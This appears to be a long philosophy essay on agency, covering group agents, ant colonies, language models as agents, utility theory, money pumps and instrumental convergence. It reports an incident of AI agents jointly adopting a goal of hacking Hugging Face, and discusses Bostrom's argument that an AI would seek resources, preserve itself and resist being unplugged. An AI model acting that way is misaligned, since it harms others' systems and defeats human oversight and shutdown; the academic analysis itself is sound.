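Some philosophers would treat the court like the market. Kirk Ludwig argues in two books on collective action (2016 and 2017) that only individuals are agents. He starts with the grammar of sentences such as "Ann and Bob lifted a table". This sentence can mean that each of them lifted the table alone, in which case there were two events with one agent each. Or it can mean that they lifted it together, in which case there was one event with two agents. The pair is not a third agent in either case.

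Ludwig extends this to institutions. A court can outlast all its judges, and a spokesman can announce its ruling without having helped to decide it. Both are possible because people accept rules about who counts as a judge and what counts as a ruling, as they do about what counts as a goal in football. An individualist can explain the discursive dilemma in the same way. Each judge intends to follow the premise-based procedure and to treat its result as official, but that result need not be anyone's belief.

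List and Pettit reply that explanations in terms of the group can capture something that explanations in terms of its members miss. If a company wants cheaper steel, we can predict that it will change suppliers when its current one raises prices. The prediction holds whoever manages the purchasing department, just as Dennett's stockbroker could have placed the same order with many different finger movements. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, adds that if treating a system as an agent explains it well, this is evidence that it really is one, in the way that successful explanations in physics are evidence for gravity. On this view, good predictions are evidence of agency but don't themselves make the system an agent.

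They can also point out that people consist of parts. List quotes Dennett's remark that a person is an assemblage of about a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism. If a collection of cells can be an agent, a court can't be ruled out as an agent just because it has members.

Ludwig has a good answer to this. Nobody can explain a person's decision by what each brain cell intended, because brain cells have no intentions. Judges do, and their intentions fully explain the verdict. A complete explanation at one level doesn't make a less detailed one false, but it removes the need to believe in an additional agent. The remaining disagreement is about whether usefulness is enough, and people who already disagree with Dennett about single organisms are unlikely to be persuaded by examples of groups.

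This argument makes the ant colony a better candidate for agency than the court. No ant intends to follow a procedure for choosing a nest or accepts rules about what counts as the colony's decision, so the individualist can't explain the choice by the members' plans. A colony resembles a brain in that respect. Ludwig could still argue that the colony isn't an agent because it has no intentions of its own, but that would be a different argument from the one about the court.

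The dispute affects how people assign blame when something goes wrong. In 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge after leaving port with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. An official inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company that ran the ferry, but the later manslaughter case collapsed. Pettit uses such cases to argue that a company can deserve blame in addition to what its members deserve. An individualist can also support fining the company, to make its managers and owners more careful, without believing that the company did anything they didn't do.

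### Who keeps the group going

López-Díaz and Gershenson's definition of biological agency requires a system to regenerate the structures it depends on, and they insist that researchers first state the scale of their claim. A colony doesn't qualify just because each ant keeps herself alive. Researchers would have to identify something that shapes how the whole colony behaves, disrupt it, and see whether the colony restores it or finds a way around the loss. If the experimenter or a host has to supply the replacement, the case for the colony's self-maintenance is weaker. López-Díaz and Gershenson would also repeat the test with other boundaries and timescales, in case the result depended on how they had divided up the system.

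For a nest-hunting colony, one candidate is the team of scouts. An experimenter could remove the active scouts during a move, then check whether other workers took over the search and whether the colony still chose well. This would show whether the colony maintains its way of making decisions or merely happens to contain enough scouts. López-Díaz and Gershenson suggest that some collectives may only inherit their members' ways of sensing and acting, while others create new ones. The colony seems to do some of each. Feinerman and Korman note that the colony makes no assessment of a nest beyond those of its scouts, but no scout can reach a quorum by herself.

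A court would do badly on this test because it usually can't appoint a new judge when one retires, raise its own budget or restore its powers if the legislature removes them. The small market would do worse, because Gode and Sunder's programs didn't supply the rule that made them efficient or the values and costs they traded on. A company comes closer to passing, since it recruits its own staff, trains them in its procedures and pays for both out of what it earns. But List and Pettit's conditions don't require any of this. Their robot is an agent on their account as long as it keeps setting the cylinders upright, even though it needs someone to charge its battery.

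## An AI system built on a language model

List and Pettit's robot sets cylinders upright by following a fixed rule. A language model could control the same robot, but random draws would then help choose every move. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model on the longer text. The output is therefore literally a random process, like a series of coin tosses, although its probabilities depend heavily on the text so far.

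### Random words and steady success

Before each draw, the model gives every token a score z. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how the scores turn into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose the robot's text so far ends with "The cylinder has fallen over, so I will", and only three tokens can follow.

| Temperature | "lift" | "push" | "ignore" |
|---|---|---|---|
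| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

The program always takes the token with the highest score at a temperature of 0 and chooses almost uniformly at a very high temperature. MEG's model of imperfect pursuit has the same form, with β in place of 1/T and expected utilities in place of scores. Initial training sets the language model's scores to match how people's texts continue, and later training adjusts them so that the model follows instructions and solves problems.

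McGregor and colleagues require an agent's behaviour to be uniquely optimal for some goal, and only deterministic behaviour can meet that requirement. The robot would therefore pass at a temperature of 0 and fail at 0.1, where it would still choose "lift" more than 99.999 per cent of the time. It is hard to believe that such a small change in temperature could turn an agent into a non-agent.

Random choices often make no difference to the result. Someone who has to walk three blocks north and three blocks east can take any of 20 shortest routes, and will arrive even if they choose one by rolling a die. Mistakes also matter less if the system can detect them and try again. If each attempt to lift the cylinder works 70 per cent of the time, a robot that retries after every failure will have it upright within five attempts 99.8 per cent of the time.

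*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, using a temperature of 0.7 in the main tests. In one task, the model had to fetch a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal square, and it succeeded in all 100 attempts. It wrote out its reasoning before each move, and once it had finished, the move it went on to make had a probability close to 1. Nearly all the randomness arose during the reasoning, so an observer who recorded only the probabilities of the final moves would have thought the model was almost deterministic.

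### Which part would be the agent

The agent could be the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. They determine how the model responds to any text, but a file of weights on a disk does nothing, and the weights usually stay the same once training ends. Two copies with identical weights can also work against each other, for example if one bargains for a buyer and the other for a seller, so the weights alone don't determine what a system is trying to do.

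A running copy has its own text, which includes its instructions and a record of everything that has happened since it started. If a tool stops working, an error message appears in that text and the copy may try another tool. Unlike a rewired thermostat, the copy can therefore respond when its actions start to have different effects, as a person can when the hot and cold taps are swapped.

The agent might instead be the persona, the character that the instructions describe. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had language models play a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach and rate cover letters that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They chose roles that shouldn't lead to different views of a letter's quality, but the role significantly changed the ratings on three of six cultural dimensions. Some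 of what looks like a model's preference may therefore belong to the character it is playing.

A wider boundary includes the tools and memory. A model that writes "delete the file" deletes nothing unless another program carries out the command. If the system keeps notes, a new copy of the model can read them and continue a project after the old copy has stopped. If an engineer replaced the model with a newer one but kept the notes, tools and instructions, the project might still continue, much as a court continues when its judges are replaced.

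Many copies can also share a goal. Levine describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, after another AI agent suggested it. Predicting what they would do required knowing that goal, but sharing a goal isn't enough to make them a group agent, just as drivers who all want to get home at five aren't one. It would also matter whether the copies divided up the work and adjusted when some of them failed.

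An observer can find out which part matters by changing one part and keeping the rest the same. If the system drops its project when someone deletes the notes, the notes were carrying the goal from one copy to the next. If it behaves the same way under any instructions, the tendency probably comes from the weights. Different tendencies in the same system may depend on different parts, which is a reason to name the candidate agent before measuring how goal-directed "the AI" is.

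### Whether models use the abilities they have

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate a lack of ability from a failure to use it, which they say earlier measures such as MEG don't do. They defined goal-directedness as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

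In one of their tasks, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model could measure a block as often as it liked, but the readings had a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the true height. With one reading each, a model would put blocks of 9 and 9.5 centimetres in the wrong order about 35 per cent of the time. Averaging nine readings of each block would reduce this to about 13 per cent.

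Everitt and colleagues estimated how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities. They gave it the measuring task on its own, recorded its errors, and simulated a builder that made the same errors and always used the two blocks that seemed tallest. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated builder's average 17.4, and the model's own average 16.8. The model's goal-directedness is then (16.8 − 15)/(17.4 − 15) = 1.8/2.4 = 0.75. A model that measured badly could still score 1 if it made the best possible use of its measurements.

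They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. The other tasks included dividing blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes while the environment randomly changed the model's actions. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but went ahead without doing so.

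Longer texts don't fully explain this, because the Gemini models generally did better when the experimenters led them through the same steps one at a time, in text that was at least as long. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they still fell short of what its abilities allowed. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made its results worse.

The models also ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks, and a separate test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower gave mostly consistent results. This suggests that the score reflects a lasting trait of each model, but that trait need not be a lack of goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with careful measuring. People also weigh a stated goal against saving effort. The scores are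 a poor guide to current systems because all eight models date from early 2025 or before, and the experimenters left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies.

In the grid experiments, GPT-OSS-20B sometimes went after a key it didn't need. When the experimenters removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves went towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67 per cent of the time. It might have had a weak second goal of collecting keys, or it might have learned from texts about games that keys are usually worth having. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just favouring one side.

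The experimenters also trained classifiers that recovered a rough map of the grid from the network's internal numbers, including the positions of the model and the goal square. Rajcic and Søgaard's classifiers had found no sign of which task their much smaller networks had learned. Having a map that includes the goal square is not the same as having the goal of reaching it, but the model's moves broadly fitted the map, so some of its wrong moves may have come from errors in the map rather than the lack of a goal.

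### Whether one utility function fits

While Everitt and colleagues gave the models a goal, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether models have preferences that nobody gave them on purpose. They wrote 500 descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between two at a time by answering only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

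They gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), to allow for inconsistent answers. The probability that a model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ gives the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a value. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84 per cent of the time.

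The larger the model, the better these utilities predicted choices that Mazeika and colleagues had not used to fit them. The largest models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples. If a fair coin had decided each comparison, this would have happened in 25 per cent. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

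In the most disputed result, Mazeika and colleagues calculated from the choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. When Khan and colleagues asked the same model about the same countries, it again favoured some over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but it chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale.

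This undermines the claim that the model has a firm exchange rate between lives, but it doesn't show that the forced choices mean nothing. A person with a slight bias might also say "no preference" when allowed to, and Mazeika and colleagues had noted that the model may deny such preferences if asked outright. To find out whether the bias matters, researchers would have to test if it affects what the model does when nobody asks about it.

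Newer studies have found both the consistency and its limits:

- *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting with seven newer models and four subjects, including countries and policies. On average, the utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the held-back choices, and never less than 88.9 per cent. As the title indicates, such preferences can nevertheless fail to motivate behaviour.
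- *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varied the statements in steps, so that a model with coherent values should favour each step more often than the one before. Current models were less coherent than earlier work had suggested, and whether a model reasoned before answering seemed to matter more than its size.
- *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found very few cycles, with scores for transitivity between 0.957 and 1. But the models violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option shouldn't change how someone compares the others. The lone ants violated it too when they visited a decoy nest.

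In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' answers to different kinds of question agree. They gave six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, a description of a person's tastes and asked what that person would pay for flights, flats and hotel rooms. Suppose a model answers that a traveller would pay up to $300 for a plain room and $450 for a better one, and the hotel charges $200 and $300. The plain room is then worth $100 more to the traveller than its price, and the better one $150 more. If asked how much the better room's price could rise before the traveller stopped preferring it, the model should answer $50.

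In 42 to 88 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model, the two methods disagreed by more than chance would explain. In 2 to 12.5 per cent, they clearly favoured opposite offers. Even the best-fitting utilities differed from the answers about hotels by 19 to 45 per cent of the typical price, but the errors for flights and flats were no more than about 6 per cent.

The models were estimating somebody else's preferences, so their answers don't show that they lack consistent preferences of their own. Ford and colleagues also didn't test people, who are inconsistent about prices too. But an AI agent that books hotels for someone would act on estimates like these, and its choice could depend on how its program phrased the question. A utility function that fits a model's answers to one kind of question well may be poor at predicting its answers to another kind.

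### How much of the error is random

Inconsistent behaviour can matter more than inconsistent answers to a survey. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things each time. They split the average error on each task into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. The paper calls the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

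On coding tasks, they recorded which automatic checks a model's program passed. Suppose a model passes a check in 24 of 30 attempts. Its average result is 0.8, where 1 is a pass, so its error is 0.2, of which 0.2² = 0.04 is bias and 0.16 is variance. Its error-incoherence, which is variance's share of the error, is therefore 80 per cent. If it passed in only three attempts, the share would be 10 per cent. For a single check, the share always equals the pass rate, so an improving model becomes more "incoherent" until it stops making errors. A high share therefore doesn't mean that the model behaves randomly most of the time.

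Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, coding and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. Errors were more inconsistent on questions that took longer reasoning or more actions. When they split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half, the longer half also had more inconsistent errors, although the success rates were similar.

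Models may give more erratic answers after long reasoning because they reason for longer when they are already unsure. When the experimenters allowed more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If length alone caused inconsistency, it should have risen. Averaging several answers also helped, since the average of E answers has 1/E of the variance. A system that acts in the world can't always use averaging, because it may be unable to undo its first attempt.

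As models in the Qwen3 family grew, their errors on easy questions became more consistent, while their errors on the hardest questions tended to become less consistent, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As these networks increased in size, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

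Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence is indirect, because neither bias nor variance measures goals. A model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia has a large bias, but no goal explains its mistake. The absent-minded driver ends up in different places on different nights, yet he is following the best policy for getting home. The tasks in the study also had clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that systematic error could dominate if developers trained a capable model to pursue a badly chosen objective.

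### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure of progress in AI agents is the time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR uses. Researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, then find the task length at which an AI system succeeds about half the time. Levine reports that the horizon on a set of software tasks has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster recently, reaching about 16 hours in May 2026.

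A horizon of 16 hours means that the system succeeds on about half of the tasks that would take a person 16 hours, though the system itself may finish much sooner. It may still be unreliable on shorter tasks. Suppose every hour's worth of human work carries the same risk of a mistake that ruins the task. With a 16-hour horizon, that risk is about 4.2 per cent, and the system would succeed nine times in ten only on tasks of up to about two and a half hours. Real tasks needn't follow this pattern.

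Long tasks usually require a system to keep to a plan, notice mistakes and recover from them, so a rising time horizon is good evidence that AI systems are getting better at these things. It is weaker evidence of agency. A pocket calculator can do sums that would take a person all day, so it would have a very long horizon on a test of such sums. Levine notes that the time horizon tracks agency through behaviour, without defining a goal or a belief. It also can't distinguish a system that adopts the task as its goal from one that completes it for some other reason.

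### Recent definitions of an AI agent

Levine calls AI systems agentic when they can pursue a goal independently. This excludes the first chatbots, which answered a question and stopped. He accepts that the goals of calculators and compilers belong entirely to the people who use them. But he thinks this explanation is no longer good enough for AI agents, because when one books the wrong flight, even its operator will ask what it was trying to do.

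Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a paper they updated in July 2026, avoid a single threshold. They describe agents by how far they have seven capacities:

1. Representation: detecting and representing the surroundings, the system's own state and its options.
2. Goal-directedness: having goals or values and using resources to pursue them.
3. Expectation: estimating how valuable each option would be.
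4. Decision-making: selecting and starting an action on that basis or another.
5. Planning and self-monitoring: carrying out sequences of actions over time.
6. Learning: revising expectations when the results differ from them.
7. Autonomy: doing all this without outside control.

A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room has a low agency profile on this account but still counts as an agent. A grain of sand carried by a current doesn't count as one, even if it follows a similar path. A motion-sensing light switch has at most a trace of agency. Chai and Railton note that people don't usually count image classifiers or AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as agents, because they only predict and categorise.

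A language model also just predicts the next token if nothing else acts on its output. If Chai and Railton's reason for leaving out AlphaFold is good, it seems to apply to the model alone and not to the same model once it controls a robot. A laboratory could likewise connect AlphaFold to machines that make and test proteins. The definition therefore suits whole systems better than the networks inside them.

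López-Díaz and Gershenson use a stricter definition, which requires a living thing's agency to come from an organisation that maintains itself. Today's AI systems would presumably not meet that standard, because people supply their computers and electricity. Everitt and colleagues mention the possibility that language models aren't best understood as agents, and cite Henry Farrell and colleagues, who describe them as cultural and social technologies. That description fits a model that summarises a library better than one that spends a day repairing software, because an observer can predict the second model more easily by knowing what it is trying to repair.

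None of these definitions excludes a system for being random. They differ more in how they treat the source of its goals. Chai and Railton observe that people still set most AI systems' final goals, which they consider a limit on autonomy, while Barandiaran and colleagues would deny such systems agency altogether for that reason. In the Hugging Face incident, each of the hundreds of agents received its goal from outside, but the goal came from inside the system if an observer draws the system's boundary around all of them and the agent that instructed them.

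## An ideal utility maximiser and what the theorems prove

Mazeika and colleagues found that a single utility function predicted most of a large language model's choices. Many arguments about advanced AI assume an agent whose choices fit such a function perfectly. No one has observed such an agent, but in the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out the conditions its preferences would have to meet.

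### Four axioms and one number

Their theorem is about lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. Write L ≽ M if the agent likes L at least as much as M, and L ≻ M if it strictly prefers L. The lottery pL + (1 − p)N gives L with probability p and N otherwise, with p strictly between 0 and 1. The axioms are:

1. Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. Either L ≽ M or M ≽ L.
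2. Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
3. Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better. If L ≻ M, then pL + (1 − p)N ≻ pM + (1 − p)N.
4. Continuity: nothing is so good or so bad that the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. If L ≻ M ≻ N, then there are probabilities p and q such that pL + (1 − p)N ≻ M ≻ qL + (1 − q)N.

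An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that

L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(ω) u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω) u(ω)

where L(ω) is the probability that L gives to the outcome ω.

For example, suppose a woman prefers a seaside holiday to a mountain holiday, and a mountain holiday to staying at home. If we give the seaside a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0, and she is indifferent between the mountains for certain and a 70 per cent chance of the seaside with a 30 per cent chance of home, then the mountains have a utility of 0.7. She would give up the mountains for an 80 per cent chance of the seaside, but not for a 60 per cent chance. As Levine notes, replacing u with au + b for any positive a represents the same preferences, so utilities of 0, 7 and 10 would describe her equally well.

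People often violate independence. The economist Maurice Allais offered a choice between 1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 5 million, an 89 per cent chance of 1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many people take the certain million, and many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of 5 million to an 11 per cent chance of 1 million. No utility function fits both choices, because the first requires 0.11 u(1 million) to be greater than 0.10 u(5 million) + 0.01 u(nothing), and the second requires it to be smaller.

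The theorem takes an agent's preferences as given, so it cannot be used to distinguish agents from non-agents. If someone declares that a fair coin is indifferent between all lotteries, these "preferences" satisfy all four axioms, since independence and continuity apply only where there is a strict preference.

### The money pump

The usual defence of the axioms is that anyone who breaks them can lose money for nothing. Suppose a trader prefers a hat to a scarf, a scarf to gloves, and gloves to a hat, and will pay one coin for each swap she likes. She starts with the hat and 30 coins. She pays to swap the hat for the gloves, the gloves for the scarf, and the scarf for the hat. She now has the same hat and 27 coins, and after ten rounds she has no coins left.

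A trader who sees the offers coming can protect herself. Suppose she knows there will be only three offers, and that they will stop if she refuses one. If she ever holds the scarf, she will pay for the hat. So when she holds the gloves, she is really choosing between keeping them and ending up with the hat and two fewer coins. She keeps the gloves, having paid one coin for something she preferred to what she had before. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) therefore looks for situations in which people pay for what they could have kept for free, even though they knew in advance what decisions they would face.

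A money pump also depends on what the trader cares about. If she enjoys swapping clothes, she may think the afternoon was worth 30 coins. A machine that accepted or refused each swap at random would eventually run out of money too, but that would be a loss to the machine only if it wanted the money.

### Choosers who vary

People often choose differently when they face the same choice twice. In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a rule for such choices. Each option x has a strength v(x), and the probability of choosing it from a set of options is

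P(x) = v(x) / Σ v(y)

where the sum runs over all the options in the set. If tea has a strength of 3 and coffee a strength of 1, someone chooses tea 75 per cent of the time. If juice, with a strength of 1, joins the menu, the probabilities become 60, 20 and 20 per cent, and tea is still three times as likely as coffee. The formulas for a language model's choice of tokens and for MEG's model of imperfect pursuit are both special cases of this rule.

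The fixed ratio gives implausible predictions when options resemble each other. Suppose a commuter takes the car half the time and a red bus half the time, and then a blue bus is added that is otherwise identical to the red one. Luce's rule gives each of the three options a probability of one third, even though the colour of a bus gives the commuter no reason to drive less. A more sensible prediction is a half for the car and a quarter for each bus.

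Random utility models, which date back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's work in 1927, can give that answer. On each occasion, the chooser draws a utility function at random and picks whatever it ranks highest. If half the functions favour the car and the rest are divided equally between the two buses, the model gives the right probabilities. Luce's rule is the special case in which each option's utility is a fixed value plus an independent random error from a Gumbel distribution. Mazeika and colleagues used bell-curve errors instead.

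In these models, adding an option can't make an existing one more popular, because a utility function that ranks an option first among three also ranks it first in any pair that includes it. The shoppers who bought the expensive camera more often after seeing a decoy break this rule, so no fixed distribution of utility functions describes them. But a fair coin fits the models if half the utility functions assigned to it rank heads first and half rank tails first. The models also don't distinguish variation within a person from variation between people. If half of all journeys are by car, the cause could be commuters who waver every morning or a city in which half the people always drive.

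### Whether competent agents must look like maximisers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of advanced AI, expects very capable AI systems to look like the ideal agent, an expected-utility maximiser. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), he argues that if an agent doesn't go round in circles or give up things it wants for nothing, we can view its behaviour as maximising expected utility. The better an AI system is at getting what it wants, the fewer such blunders it should make, and people are unlikely to notice one that a much cleverer system has missed.

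This doesn't require the system to calculate expected utilities. *Agency and Coherence* quotes Yudkowsky's example of an agent that trades five apples for something on Monday, trades that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples. If training penalises the lost apple, the agent's separate habits will become consistent with each other, even though no part of it checks them all. The post adds that natural selection could have the same effect. Among creatures with random reflexes, those that keep undoing their own work will reach food less often than those that don't. Once consistent creatures are common, they can also exploit the inconsistent ones.

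A commenter on the post points out that being consistent may take more time. Suppose a careful agent takes 1 second per step, while a hasty one takes 0.99 seconds but makes a mistake on 1 per cent of steps. On any task of up to 68 steps, the hasty agent will more often than not finish first without a mistake.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a more basic objection. Imagine a robot that twitches on the floor because a random number generator controls its motors. Let h be everything that has happened so far, and a the robot's next movement. Define

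U(h, a) = 1 if the robot does a after h, and 0 otherwise

The robot maximises this function perfectly. If it breaks down, the function gave the highest score to breaking down at that moment. When the twitches are truly random, nobody can write the function until the twitches have happened, since McGregor and colleagues proved that only deterministic behaviour can be uniquely optimal. But once any behaviour has been recorded, some such function will fit it. If "maximises expected utility" describes every system, it can't show that a particular system is dangerous or has a goal.

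Shah's construction works because the axioms put no limit on what counts as an outcome. The trader who went round in a circle has plainly lost if an outcome is a snapshot of the world, such as who has which clothes and how many coins. But if an outcome is a whole history, including the agent's own acts, the circle may be what she wanted. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. This looks like a money pump because he ends up where he started with less money, but he wanted a few days in Paris.

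One answer to Shah is that the robot's utility function is useless for predicting its next twitch. Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts that every object maximises a function of this kind, but argues that if something is worth modelling as a utility maximiser, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to the person using the model. Like Dennett's reply about the lectern, this answer is sound, but it relies on the model's usefulness to establish goal-directedness, which the theorem was supposed to establish.

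Others reply that training will rule out such strange utility functions. Developers usually score AI systems on results, so a system that preferred going in circles would score poorly, and training would remove that preference. This is a good reason to expect many systems to care about outcomes, but it depends on how people train AI and doesn't follow from the axioms. Levine also warns that a system trained to earn a reward often doesn't adopt that reward as its goal, especially in environments unlike the ones it trained in.

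Grace defends a weaker version of Yudkowsky's claim. She accepts that consistency is logically compatible with any behaviour, but argues that it can still make some behaviour more likely. She also distinguishes how an agent looks from what is going on inside it. For example, suppose there are two parked cars, and the couple in the first are chatting happily. In the second, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are standing still, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their argument.

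Suppose an AI assistant buys someone a gym membership for $5 a week and upgrades it to one with morning classes for $7. It then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now has a worse membership for $6 than they had for $5. If the assistant wants its user to have a good membership and more money, but weighs the two differently each time, it has a reason to change, even though an observer could invent a utility function that favours this sequence. Its makers also have a reason to change it, and competitors without the fault will do better.

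Grace expects such changes to be modest and to make the agent more effective. Suppose a creature sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen. It is more likely to settle on a rate of about twelve than to develop an unrelated desire, such as to ride a dolphin. It will then waste less and get more of what it already wanted. She doesn't conclude that advanced AI will have goals, because nobody knows how strong the pressure is. People still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years of it.

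Grace's argument also requires the creature to have something like preferences, so the pressure she describes would affect the gym assistant but not the twitching robot. Shah agrees that if we assume an agent cares about fairly simple things, we can expect it to pursue them consistently, but he thinks that assumption already gives the agent goals.

### Whether there are any coherence theorems

People often support Yudkowsky's conclusion by citing "coherence theorems", which are supposed to show that any agent that can't be represented as an expected-utility maximiser is liable to choose a strategy that is worse for it in some respect and better in none. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, checked the theorems usually cited and found that none of them shows this.

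Losses play no part in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Dutch book arguments do involve losses, but they concern beliefs. Suppose a man thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain and a 60 per cent chance of no rain. He will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't, so he is certain to lose 20 cents. This shows that something is wrong with his probabilities, but it doesn't limit what he can want. The complete class theorem does link avoiding losses to maximising expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

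Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who tried to derive expected utility from avoiding losses alone. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats one of his examples, in which a traveller prefers San Francisco to San Jose, San Jose to Oakland and Oakland to San Francisco, and so wastes a lot of money on taxis. A money pump like this shows only that strict preferences shouldn't form a cycle, which is a weaker condition than transitivity.

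To illustrate the difference, suppose a man is offered 100 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. He can't taste a difference of one grain, so he is indifferent between neighbouring cups, but he prefers the first cup to the hundredth. His strict preferences contain no cycle. Yet no utility function represents his preferences, because it would have to give neighbouring cups equal utility, which would make the first and last equal too. Someone could lead him from the first cup to the last by free swaps and then charge him to go back, but he could refuse any of the free swaps without acting against his preferences.

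Thornley mainly argues against completeness, since an agent that has no preference between some options can avoid sure losses by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Gustafsson offers a money pump for completeness, but Thornley argues that this policy defeats it, and Gustafsson's pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness.

Shah replied with a small theorem. Suppose that for any two possible worlds, there is a definite sum an agent would pay to switch from one to the other, and that no round trip makes it pay overall. If it would pay to go from the first world to the second, and from the second to the third, then someone would have to pay it to go from the third back to the first. Thornley accepted the proof but noted that it, too, establishes only that there are no cycles. Shah then agreed that no theorem meets Thornley's definition, but found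 the definition odd because people seldom list every assumption when they summarise a theorem in ordinary language. Shah thinks the more important gap is the assumption that the AI has goals at all.

### Common means to different ends

Even if an agent maximises a utility function, we may not know which one. Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argue that we can still predict some of its behaviour, because certain means are useful for almost any end. This thesis is called instrumental convergence. Bostrom lists preserving oneself, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology, and acquiring more resources. He argues that even an AI whose only goal was to calculate digits of π would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and to get rid of people who might threaten it.

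To get from "more computers would produce more digits" to "the AI has a reason to get more computers", the argument needs a utility function over outcomes. The step works if the AI's utility rises with every digit in the world, however the digit got there. But if its utility depended only on its present act, and the best act was always to write the next digit, stopping to build computers would be a mistake, however many digits they might later produce. Predicting that this AI would seek resources would require a separate premise about which acts it values. *Against Instrumental Convergence* makes a similar point about utility functions that merely encode an agent's decision procedure. Such a function is as complicated as the agent itself, so no simple conclusion follows from its existence.

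But an agent can value its own acts and still want resources. Suppose a robot wants to twitch as many times as possible. Its battery is good for 100 twitches, and plugging itself in uses 10 of them but provides another 100. It will twitch 190 times if it recharges and 100 times if it doesn't, so it has a reason to find a socket and stop anyone from unplugging it. For this robot, the total number of twitches is an outcome like any other. The argument fails only for agents that don't care how their present acts affect their later ones.

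Gallow also argues, in *Instrumental Divergence*, that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. Having a billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but few people try to become billionaires, because it would take a long time and they would probably fail. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, likewise separates the two claims in Bostrom's definition.

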